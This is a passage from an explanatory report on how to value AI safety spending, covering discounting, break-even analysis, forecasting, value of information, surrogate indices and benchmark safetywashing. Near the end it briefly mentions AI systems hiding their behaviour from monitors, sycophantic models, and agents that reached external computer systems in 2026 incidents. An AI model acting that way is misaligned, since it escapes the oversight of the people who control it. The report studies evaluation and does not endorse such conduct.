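centuries' value on average. The case for a long horizon can therefore survive a good deal of doubt, but over 95 percent of the value comes from a scenario that the funder considers unlikely.

### How long an effect has to last

Tarsney's model allows for any later event that erases the effect of a programme. If a grant prevents extinction this century, a later catastrophe could still destroy civilisation, and the grant would make no difference from then on. The effect would also end at the point when, had humanity died out, another intelligent species would have evolved and built a civilisation in its place.

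If such events happen at a yearly rate k, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−kt), and the effect lasts 1/k years on average. For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the expected benefit is then approximately

p × V/k,

where p is the increase in the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and V is the value it produces each year after that. The rate k works like a discount rate, though it measures the chance that the effect has disappeared.

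Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. For spending on existential risk, he chooses a deliberately low p, assuming that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by 1 percentage point if it did nothing else for the whole period. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that effort, which gives a p of 2 × 10^(−14). With V at 6 billion healthy years, spending on existential risk does more good only if erasing events happen less than once in about 80 million years. Tarsney considers that extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve sooner.

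Space settlement makes the condition much easier to meet, because the value at stake grows as people reach more stars. If settlement starts in a thousand years and people travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the grant is the better option as long as erasing events happen less than once in about 7,400 years. A less pessimistic p also makes the condition easier to meet. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and the Solar System eventually held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the grant would be the better option even with one erasing event every 170 years and no settlement of other stars.

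The rate of erasing events also determines the horizon. If humanity settles space and one such event occurs every 100,000 years, 99 percent of the value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, and that they have less reason to plan for billions.

The model gives more value to changes that would last and that nobody would make later if the first attempt failed. Preventing extinction meets both conditions well, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Better laws and values meet them less well because later generations may undo these improvements or adopt them anyway. An evaluator who claims benefits over thousands of years should therefore explain what would stop later events from cancelling them.

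### Whether a later life counts for less

The estimates so far give a life the same weight whenever it is lived. Pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience alone, gives later lives less weight. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 0.5 percent a year, the rate in British guidance, a constant population over the whole future is worth as much as 200 undiscounted years. At this rate, the value of $100 spent on AI safety in their restrictive estimate would fall from 100 lives to about 0.02, slightly less than the value of $100 spent on malaria nets.

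Frank Ramsey, whose rule the British Treasury uses, rejected pure time preference in 1928. Parfit likewise thought that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. With a pure time preference rate of 0.5 percent a year, one death today would outweigh 146 deaths a thousand years from now, simply because of the date. Most moral philosophers find this unacceptable. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of experts on discounting in which 38 percent agreed with a zero rate.

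Some philosophers defend giving more weight to people alive today, much as people give more weight to their families. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this could justify enough discounting to defeat their argument. Loyalty to the living also gives little reason to value a life in the year 3000 above one in the year 4000, whereas a constant discount rate makes the earlier life count 146 times as much.

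Another defence is that a zero rate would require people today to sacrifice too much. If the future is vast and all lives count equally, the present generation may have to give up much of its wealth for later ones. Shulman and Thornley's point about voters is a political version of this objection.

Thorstad offers critics of longtermism a way to discount the future without claiming that later people matter less. A 20 percent risk of extinction each century reduces the expected value of later centuries as much as a discount rate of about 0.22 percent a year would, because later people may never exist. But the reduction grows more slowly once the risk falls, so it can't replace pure time preference for someone who expects the danger to pass.

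### Whether anyone can know if distant effects are good

Another objection is that nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. Even a shopping trip may affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such accidental effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Safety research is different because it has a purpose, and they think it would be too pessimistic to assume it is no more likely to succeed than to do harm.

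This reply is weaker when the intended effect could be harmful. Technology that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and Thorstad reports that Ord and others advise against developing it for that reason. Preventing extinction is also good only if future lives are good on the whole. Greaves and MacAskill assume they are, but add that work on AI could improve a future that would otherwise be bad.

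People may also overlook what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who try to help later generations by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, because they have no idea what science will achieve. Greaves and MacAskill think today's planners can assign some probability to possibilities they haven't thought of, then act on their best estimate. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't show that the best estimate is much better than a guess.

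The evidence on forecasting supports some caution. Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's research, which found that experts' political predictions became much less accurate within five years but remained better than chance. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts over more than a century. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no one would rationally rely on a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead.

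Preventing extinction requires less foresight than most long-term plans because a planner doesn't have to predict what later societies will be like, but the planner still has to know that the work lowers the risk. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable person would estimate the benefit of AI safety spending at as little as 0.001 lives per $100. They are less sure when a person holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one, since malaria nets might be the better choice under the most pessimistic probabilities in the range.

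### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even if the effects are good on average, the average may come almost entirely from very unlikely outcomes. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to act on such averages however unlikely the outcomes are. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and donating $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance.

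Suppose someone gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance and, if it happens, gives another 1 in 1,000 chance to erasing events occurring at most once in a million years. Tarsney finds that the grant against existential risk is then worth about 47 times as much as the public health grant, even with the very low p, but accepts that this advantage could depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10^(−18) or less.

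Some longtermists reply that the probabilities aren't so small. The forum reply to Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. His view makes a long future more plausible, but the chance that a particular donation decides whether humanity gets there remains tiny. Tarsney notes that to prefer public health, someone who thinks space settlement is likely and that $1 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction might have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of 10^(−8) or more.

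Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems, because there is no agreed level below which they stop mattering. Tarsney earlier proposed a rule that sometimes lets people ignore small probabilities, but less often when they are very uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what they do. He thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough to require prioritizing existential risk reduction when it has the higher expected value. But he calls the case borderline, because other reasonable estimates would permit a donor to choose public health.

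## Valuing safety work whose effect on risk cannot be measured

An evaluation of AI safety spending multiplies the value at stake by the amount the spending lowers the risk, whether it counts only people alive today or every later generation as well. Nobody has measured that amount. An analyst can still work out how large it would have to be to justify the spending, or ask forecasters to estimate it. The analyst can also value the spending by the decisions it improves or the choices it keeps open.

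### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds the smallest benefit that would repay a given cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a blog post on environmental policy, gives the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project fails only if an otter is worth at least $5,000. An official who can't put a price on an otter may still be confident that its value is above or below that figure.

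For AI safety, the unknown is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe at which a programme repays its cost. Suppose a $1 billion programme protects 340 million Americans from a catastrophe that would kill them all. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by

$1 billion / (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.0000003,

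or about 1 in 3.4 million. That would save 100 lives on average. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of Americans, the cut would have to be ten times as large.

This calculation assumes a single cut in risk with no delay. If a programme lowers the risk every year, the break-even point depends on the evaluation horizon. The table uses the earlier invented programme, which costs $1 billion today and protects people from year 4 on, with a discount rate of 3 percent.

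| Last year counted | Yearly cut in each person's risk needed to break even | Lives saved per year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1 in 6 million | 57 |
| Year 10 | 1 in 19 million | 18 |
| Year 20 | 1 in 41 million | 8 |
| No cut-off | 1 in 104 million | 3 |

The twenty-year horizon requires about a seventh of the yearly cut that the five-year horizon requires. Two officials who use different horizons may therefore disagree about whether the required effect is plausible, even if they agree on everything else.

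*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis for US regulations whose benefits agencies can't quantify. Sunstein, a legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. On most reasonable assumptions, the shortfall was at least $200 million. The department approved the rule anyway, partly because it would protect small children, some of whom are killed by their own parents' cars. The break-even question is whether benefits of this kind are worth the $200 million shortfall.

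People can answer that question, or the one about otters, by consulting their values, because they mainly lack a price. In AI safety, there is an official price for a life, but the amount by which the work reduces risk is unknown. Nobody can tell by reflecting on their values whether a research grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 3.4 million.

Sunstein suggests looking for upper or lower bounds. A programme can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the whole risk below 1 in 3.4 million should reject the $1 billion programme. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the level that Yann LeCun considers too high, the programme must remove about 0.3 percent of it to justify its cost, compared with about 0.003 percent if the risk is 1 percent.

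Another suggestion is to compare AI safety spending with spending on a better-understood risk, such as asteroid strikes. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the $3 billion asteroid programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 1.1 million. Chevalier guesses that it achieved nearly fourteen times that reduction over ten years. But she considers the technology for reducing AI risk much less well defined, so the comparison is little help in estimating how far a billion dollars would reduce that risk.

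When neither approach works, Sunstein asks agencies to state what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. For example, if the risk is 1 percent and a $1 billion research programme would remove a tenth of it if successful, the programme breaks even with a 1 in 3,400 chance of success. Researchers can debate that figure more usefully, since they know something about how often ambitious projects succeed.

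Break-even analysis can't rank programmes that cost the same and protect the same people over the same years, because they all have the same break-even point, even if one is excellent and another useless. The required effect is so small that people can claim almost any project reaches it. Some projects may raise the risk by a similar amount, for instance by helping companies build stronger models sooner.

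The method is more informative when a proposal passes only narrowly. On their cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley value their package against catastrophes at $646 billion, and it would cost $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would break even at 0.062, so their cautious case fails if the true reduction is half what they assume.

### Asking forecasters

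Forecasters can estimate how much a safety measure reduces risk by giving the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The difference is the estimated reduction. The AI Futures Project's figures of 75 percent without outside assessors and a cap on risk, and about 40 percent with them, can be read as an estimated reduction of about 35 percentage points.

Forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. Governments are more likely to license AI developers after an alarming incident, so a forecaster may reasonably expect more danger in a world with licensing, even if licensing helps. To isolate the measure's effect, the organiser can ask what would happen if a lottery decided whether it took effect.

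Forecasters disagree too much for their estimates to reveal small effects. Suppose their estimates of a measure's effect have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average of 100 independent estimates then has a standard error of 0.2 points, which is precise enough for a national policy that might lower the risk by 5 points. But the $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by just 0.00003 points. Reducing the standard error to that size would take more than four billion forecasters, and would not remove any mistake they all shared.

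The best evidence on how well people forecast such risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people, including experts on particular threats and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions, answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and were rewarded both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

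A forecast of the total risk doesn't show how much of it a programme would remove. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the tournament's forecasts to put a dollar value on a 1 percent reduction in catastrophic risk. One version of the estimate stops at 2050, for readers who think a catastrophe by 2030 is very unlikely and doubt that anyone can influence events as late as 2100. Every version assumes the 1 percent reduction, so a funder would still have to show that its programme achieves it.

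By mid-2025, the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
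| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not independent, but they do suggest that skilled people can share a blind spot about AI. Forecasters made the opposite error with climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. An analyst therefore can't correct such forecasts by assuming that people always underestimate technology.

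Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and didn't outperform the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. These rules would be of little use for predicting a first catastrophe, because the trend before it would contain only years without one.

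### Questions that resolve too late

Organisers usually score a probability forecast by how far it was from the outcome. A common method is the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is lowest when f equals q. The rule therefore rewards people for stating what they believe.

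A scoring rule can't reward accurate forecasts until the outcome is known. For a question about extinction by 2100, that would be too late to reward most of today's forecasters or to guide today's spending, and if extinction happened, no forecaster would be alive to be rewarded. A single outcome is also weak evidence of who forecast well. If the true risk is 5 percent and nothing happens, a forecast of 1 percent scores better than a forecast of 5 percent. When forecasters estimate the risk both with and without a safety measure, only one of the two estimates can be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

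Organisers can score people on short-range questions and give more weight to the long-range views of those who do well. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament doesn't support this so far, because the institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. Accuracy on questions about the next three years therefore doesn't show whose estimate of existential risk is better. However, the analysis used only 38 questions, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

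Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say, which the organiser can check within weeks. This rewards careful thought if the other group also thinks carefully, but it also rewards shared mistakes. Both groups in the tournament gave low probabilities to the AI results, so a participant could have scored well by correctly predicting the other group's answers while being wrong about AI.

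The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The results will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, whereas Tetlock saw experts' political predictions lose much of their accuracy within five years.

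### What a test is worth before a decision

An analyst can calculate the value of some safety work from its effect on a particular decision. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when someone learns something before choosing.

Suppose a new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a company releases a dangerous system without protection, the loss is 100, and protecting a system costs 20. Without a test, the company should release the system unprotected, because the expected loss of 10 is less than the cost of protection. With a perfect free test, the company pays for protection only if the system is dangerous, so the expected cost falls to 2 and the test is worth 8. If the result comes after the release, when the harm can no longer be prevented, the test has no value for that decision.

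| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The test is worth the most at 20 percent, where releasing and protecting have the same expected cost. At 1 or 90 percent, the company already has a fairly good idea of what to do, so the result is unlikely to change its choice.

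A late result keeps some value if the harm builds up gradually. Suppose the loss of 100 spreads evenly over ten months after release, and the company can add protection at any time. If the test reports after t months, it is worth

0.1 × (100 − 10t − 20) = 8 − t.

Each month of delay reduces the test's value by 1, and after eight months the test is worthless. A more accurate study that takes three months longer is therefore worth the wait only if it improves the decision by more than 3.

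Real tests make mistakes. A test that catches 70 percent of dangerous systems and raises false alarms for 10 percent of safe ones is worth 3.8. If it instead raised false alarms for 40 percent of safe systems, only about 16 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Protecting the system after an alarm would then cost more on average than it saved, so the company should ignore the alarms and the test would be worth nothing.

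Larger stakes can also make an imperfect test worthless. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the company should protect every system unless it was almost sure that the system was safe. Even after a clean result from the better of the two imperfect tests, there is still a 3.6 percent chance of danger, with an expected loss of about 360, so the company should pay 20 for protection whatever the result. A clean result would justify skipping protection only if the test missed fewer than 1.6 percent of dangerous systems.

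The method also assumes that someone will act on the test result. If a company would release its system anyway to keep up with a rival, even a perfect test can't improve that release. The result might still influence a regulator or the company's next model, so the evaluation horizon should run until the last decision the result could change. The 10 percent chance of danger remains a judgment, but the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

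### Keeping choices open

Like a test, waiting can be valuable because the decision-maker may learn more before acting. Economists call this quasi-option value when the outcome is uncertain and the action is irreversible. It is a form of option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD traces the idea of quasi-option value to two works from 1974, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry.

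Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy. It can't recall them afterwards. The model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and publication is worth 30 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or 4, so publishing would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the company waits a year, it loses 5 of the benefit but finds out whether the model is dangerous. It then publishes only a safe model, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 25, or 20, which is 16 more than publishing now.

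The whole advantage of waiting comes from what the company learns during the year. If it would learn nothing, or if it could recall the weights before they did any harm, it should publish at once.

Similar reasoning can favour delaying regulation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023) urges the White House budget office to encourage wide use of real options analysis, which applies option value to investments and rules. Agencies would consider how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its effects are and what they might learn by postponing it. For AI, this is a reason for caution about rules that would be hard to repeal. But postponing a rule doesn't keep every choice open if an irreversible catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Giving the rule an expiry date may be better, because it could then start early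 and still be easier to undo.

Learning can also favour early spending, if a small step now makes a larger response possible later. Suppose a future AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and researchers will know in three years whether it is. Protection costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, but only a team trained in advance can provide it. Buying full protection now would cost 20 to prevent an expected loss of 10. Doing nothing would leave the expected loss at 10. Training the team now costs 1, and the company then pays 20 for protection only if the danger turns out to be real. The expected cost is

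1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

The training therefore saves 7 on average. But in nine cases out of ten, nobody will need the team's protection, and an evaluation that ends before year three will record only the cost. The best plan is to take the cheap step now and delay the large commitment it makes possible.

A project's value also depends on whether what it pays for can be put to other uses. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which have few other uses. A data centre built around a single security method carries a similar risk, while a trained researcher can usually move to another problem. If two projects offer the same expected benefit, the one that leaves more options open is worth more.

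In a 2026 review, Freeman and Groom prefer options methods to standard discounting for irreversible losses, and point out that greater uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable. The British government warns in its guidance that these methods need a probability for each scenario and can give a false impression of accuracy. Freeman and Groom reply that present values under uncertainty need probabilities too. They cite a survey in which well over a third of US firms said they always or almost always used real options analysis, and they report that the Dutch government has used it for the development of Rotterdam's harbour.

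When nobody can give meaningful probabilities, economists call the situation Knightian uncertainty. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic disruption from AI as a possible example, though they warn that people often use the term when probabilities are merely hard to estimate. One way to decide without probabilities is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's result and the best result available in that situation. In the example of the company's test, protecting a safe system wastes 20, so the regret is 20. Releasing a dangerous one costs 100 instead of the 20 for protection, so the regret is 80. The company would therefore choose protection under this rule, although release had the lower expected cost. But it would make the same choice if the chance of danger were one in a million, so the rule is a poor guide when people have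 good reason to think a danger is remote.

### What each method can support

| Decision | Most useful method | What the analyst still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a programme's cost is clearly too high | Break-even analysis | An upper limit on the risk the programme could remove |
| Which of two large policies lowers the risk more | Forecasts with and without each policy | Whether the forecasters share the same mistakes |
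| Whether to pay for a test, and how long to wait for it | Value of information | Who will act on the result, and by when |
| Whether to commit fully, start small or wait | Option value | How likely the danger is, and whether the learning will come in time |

Of these, testing before a release has the best-supported value because it informs a known decision on a known date. Analysts can measure a test's error rate on systems built to be dangerous in known ways, although the rate may differ for dangers nobody has thought of. Long-term research is harder to value because it may affect decisions that nobody can yet name. A funder can calculate how much the research must lower risk to break even and count the options it creates, but has to judge whether it will lower risk that much.

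Forecasts are most useful for policies with large effects. For a single grant, a funder would do better to ask specialists whether the project is likely to succeed and what it would change if it did, then compare their answers with the break-even point. If the grant clears that point under every plausible answer, more precise estimates wouldn't change the decision. If it does so only under some, a small first payment can give the funder time to learn more, provided that early results help predict the eventual effect.

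## Short-term measures as stand-ins for long-run results

A surrogate is a short-term outcome that people use to predict a long-term one. Cancer researchers, for example, often judge a treatment by tumour size, because comparing survival would take years. For much the same reason, AI safety funders look at test scores, papers and course completions. Economists have worked out when this substitution is sound and have tested it on programmes whose long-run results are now known.

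### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records whether each person received the treatment, along with their short-term outcomes. The second follows different people for longer and records their short-term and long-term outcomes, but it doesn't need to show who received the treatment.

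Suppose a school district has tried smaller classes and wants to know whether they will raise graduation rates years later. With invented numbers, the steps are as follows:

1. In older school records, the analyst measures how test scores predict graduation. Each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with 0.2.
2. In the experiment, the analyst compares the two groups' scores. Pupils in small classes score 5 points higher in maths and 3 points higher in reading.
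3. The analyst applies the first result to the second. The predicted effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.6 percentage points.

In general, let Y be the long-term outcome, S the surrogates, X what the analyst knows about people before the treatment, and P the dataset they belong to (E for the experiment, O for the older records). The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome for someone with given surrogates and background:

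μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O].

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group. It equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold. Below, W shows whether a person received the treatment, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Here Y(1) and S(1) are a person's outcomes with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) their outcomes without it. Among people with the same background, those who would do well anyway are no more likely to receive the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
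- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once the analyst knows a person's surrogates and background, knowing whether they received the treatment doesn't help to predict the long-term outcome. The treatment works only through the surrogates.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same surrogates and background have the same long-term prospects in both datasets.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Small classes might also teach self-discipline, which helps pupils graduate but doesn't show up in test scores, so the index would miss part of the benefit. The assumption also fails if something the analyst can't see, such as support from parents, raises both scores and graduation. An analyst relying on the older records would then overestimate how much raising scores helps pupils graduate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant of the method for hidden causes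 of this kind.

Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, so an analyst can't use them to test surrogacy. Researchers with fuller data have found cases where it fails. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a paper on predicting long-term effects from short experiments, reports a clear violation.

A small violation causes a limited error. Suppose that treated and untreated people with the same surrogates and background differ by at most c in their expected long-term outcome. If the other two assumptions hold, Athey and colleagues' formula implies that the estimate is wrong by at most c. An analyst who can't put a limit on c can limit the error only if the outcome has a limited range.

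### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those years.

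For the test, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict employment over nine years. They then applied that relationship to the early results from Riverside. The table compares their predictions, in percentage points, with those from the simpler method of assuming the early effect will last.

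| Quarters of data | Early effect on employment | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual effect over nine years | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The effect after six quarters was nearly twice the long-run effect because the control group later partly caught up. The index came within 0.3 points of the long-run effect seven and a half years early. It was also more precise, since random events in people's later careers don't affect it. The paper's abstract reports a 35 percent reduction in the standard error, but its detailed results show a larger one, from 1.2 points to 0.6. These standard errors measure only chance variation, not the error from a false assumption.

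When Athey and colleagues tested their assumptions against the data they had set aside, surrogacy passed at six quarters but comparability failed. Riverside's participants had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. The prediction was still close, but an analyst without the nine-year data could not have known that. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so an analyst couldn't tell whether the programme helped.

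The choice of six quarters also depends on hindsight. An analyst who stopped after three would have predicted 4.2 points, a third too low, with no sign that anything was wrong. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a shared library of which surrogates have matched long-run results for each kind of programme. Evaluators of a new job-training scheme could then rely on the record of earlier ones.

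### Nine trials with a consistent bias

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied the method to nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials ran for 5 to 20 years and covered programmes including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. For each trial, they hid the long-term outcome, predicted it from earlier surveys and compared the prediction with the actual outcome.

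Every version of the method tested gave estimates that were too low on average. The mean true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the estimates fell short by about 0.05 to 0.07, missing roughly half of it. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. Based on the average trend across the trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would be estimated at 0.09.

Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is missing surrogates, since part of each programme's benefit reached people in ways the early surveys didn't measure. They had chosen favourable conditions by estimating the link between early and late outcomes from the trial's own control group, which largely avoids the comparability problem. They also found no sign that models with more accurate predictions of the long-term outcome produced less bias. This matters when choosing a surrogate, because a measure can predict an outcome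 very well and still miss a programme's effect on it.

They suggest reading the estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but this holds only on average, because the errors varied widely and some estimates were too high. A funder who ranks programmes by such estimates will also tend to undervalue those whose benefits come about in the least visible ways.

### What carries over to AI safety

For a catastrophe caused by AI, the second dataset doesn't exist. An analyst would need records of many AI systems, showing their early test results and whether each later caused a catastrophe. So far, the catastrophe column would contain only zeros. A statistical model fitted to these records would predict zero for every test score, so the estimated benefit of every safety programme under the surrogate index would also be zero.

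Analysts can study lesser outcomes, such as agents breaking into computer systems, models helping criminals, or thefts of model weights. These happen often enough for analysts to count them, at least in principle. They could then learn which test results go with fewer incidents, and a developer could switch a safeguard on for a random half of its users to measure the effect directly.

Estimating how much a drop in incidents lowers the risk of catastrophe still requires judgment, because incident data do not show how much of that risk comes from the same kind of failure. Suppose a monitoring tool halves the number of incidents. If 80 percent of the risk of catastrophe comes from failures of the same kind, the tool removes about 40 percent of the risk. If only 10 percent does, because the worst failures would come from systems that hide their behaviour from monitors, it removes about 5 percent.

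Comparability is also harder to defend for AI than for job training. One generation of AI models may differ from the next more than people in Riverside differed from people in Los Angeles. A link that analysts find between test scores and incidents in today's models can go out of date, as safety methods do.

Many safety measures also have no end date. Monitoring, unlike a course for researchers, continues indefinitely, and each further month of it has its own effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the ordinary surrogate index is biased for such measures unless the later months have no direct effect. They developed a version that accounts for continuing treatment and tested it in two experiments on the messaging platform WeChat, each with over a million users. It cut the bias by about 60 percent compared with simpler forecasts. A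 safety team could use the same approach for incident rates if it had data on enough incidents.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Scores are available within days and cost little, which makes them an appealing stand-in for long-run results. But many benchmark scores rise whenever models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety.

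In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely chat models' ranking on each of several safety benchmarks followed their ranking on general capability. They collected the scores of 26 models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. A single factor explained about 71 percent of the variation in these scores, and they used each model's score on that factor to measure its capability. The next table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

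| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding bias when information is missing | −37% |
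| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent. By that standard, the first four benchmarks largely measure general ability. A company can train a larger model, report a better score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

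A funder who sees a truthfulness score rise during a grant can't credit the grant with the whole increase, because the next model would probably have scored higher anyway. Comparing the same model with and without the new method avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues' results on calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, show why this matters. Across different language models, the Brier score, which is also used to score forecasters, had a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy, while another measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20 percent. The Brier score can still help to compare techniques on a single model.

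A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still matter for safety, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the correlation suggests that ordinary development will deliver much of the improvement without safety funding. The negative correlations are more useful to a funder because they point to problems that grew worse as models improved. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current systems.

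### Failures found before release

Developers and outside testers also count the failures they find before a model's release. This count is more closely tied to harm than a general score is, but a high count can mean either that the testing was thorough or that the model had many flaws. It also doesn't show how many flaws the testers missed, which is the number that matters. A team that finds 20 of a model's 40 serious flaws reports more than twice as many as a team that finds 9 of 10, but it misses 20 flaws instead of one.

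Two teams that search separately can estimate how many flaws remain unfound. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, and those may well be the most dangerous ones.

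Incidents after the tests offer a stronger check. In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' agents reached external computer systems, so analysts can compare earlier evaluations with real outcomes. To judge whether the evaluations predicted these incidents, analysts also need results that evaluators recorded beforehand. They must also know how many models with similar results caused no trouble, because a warning that applies to every advanced model doesn't help identify which one will reach external systems.

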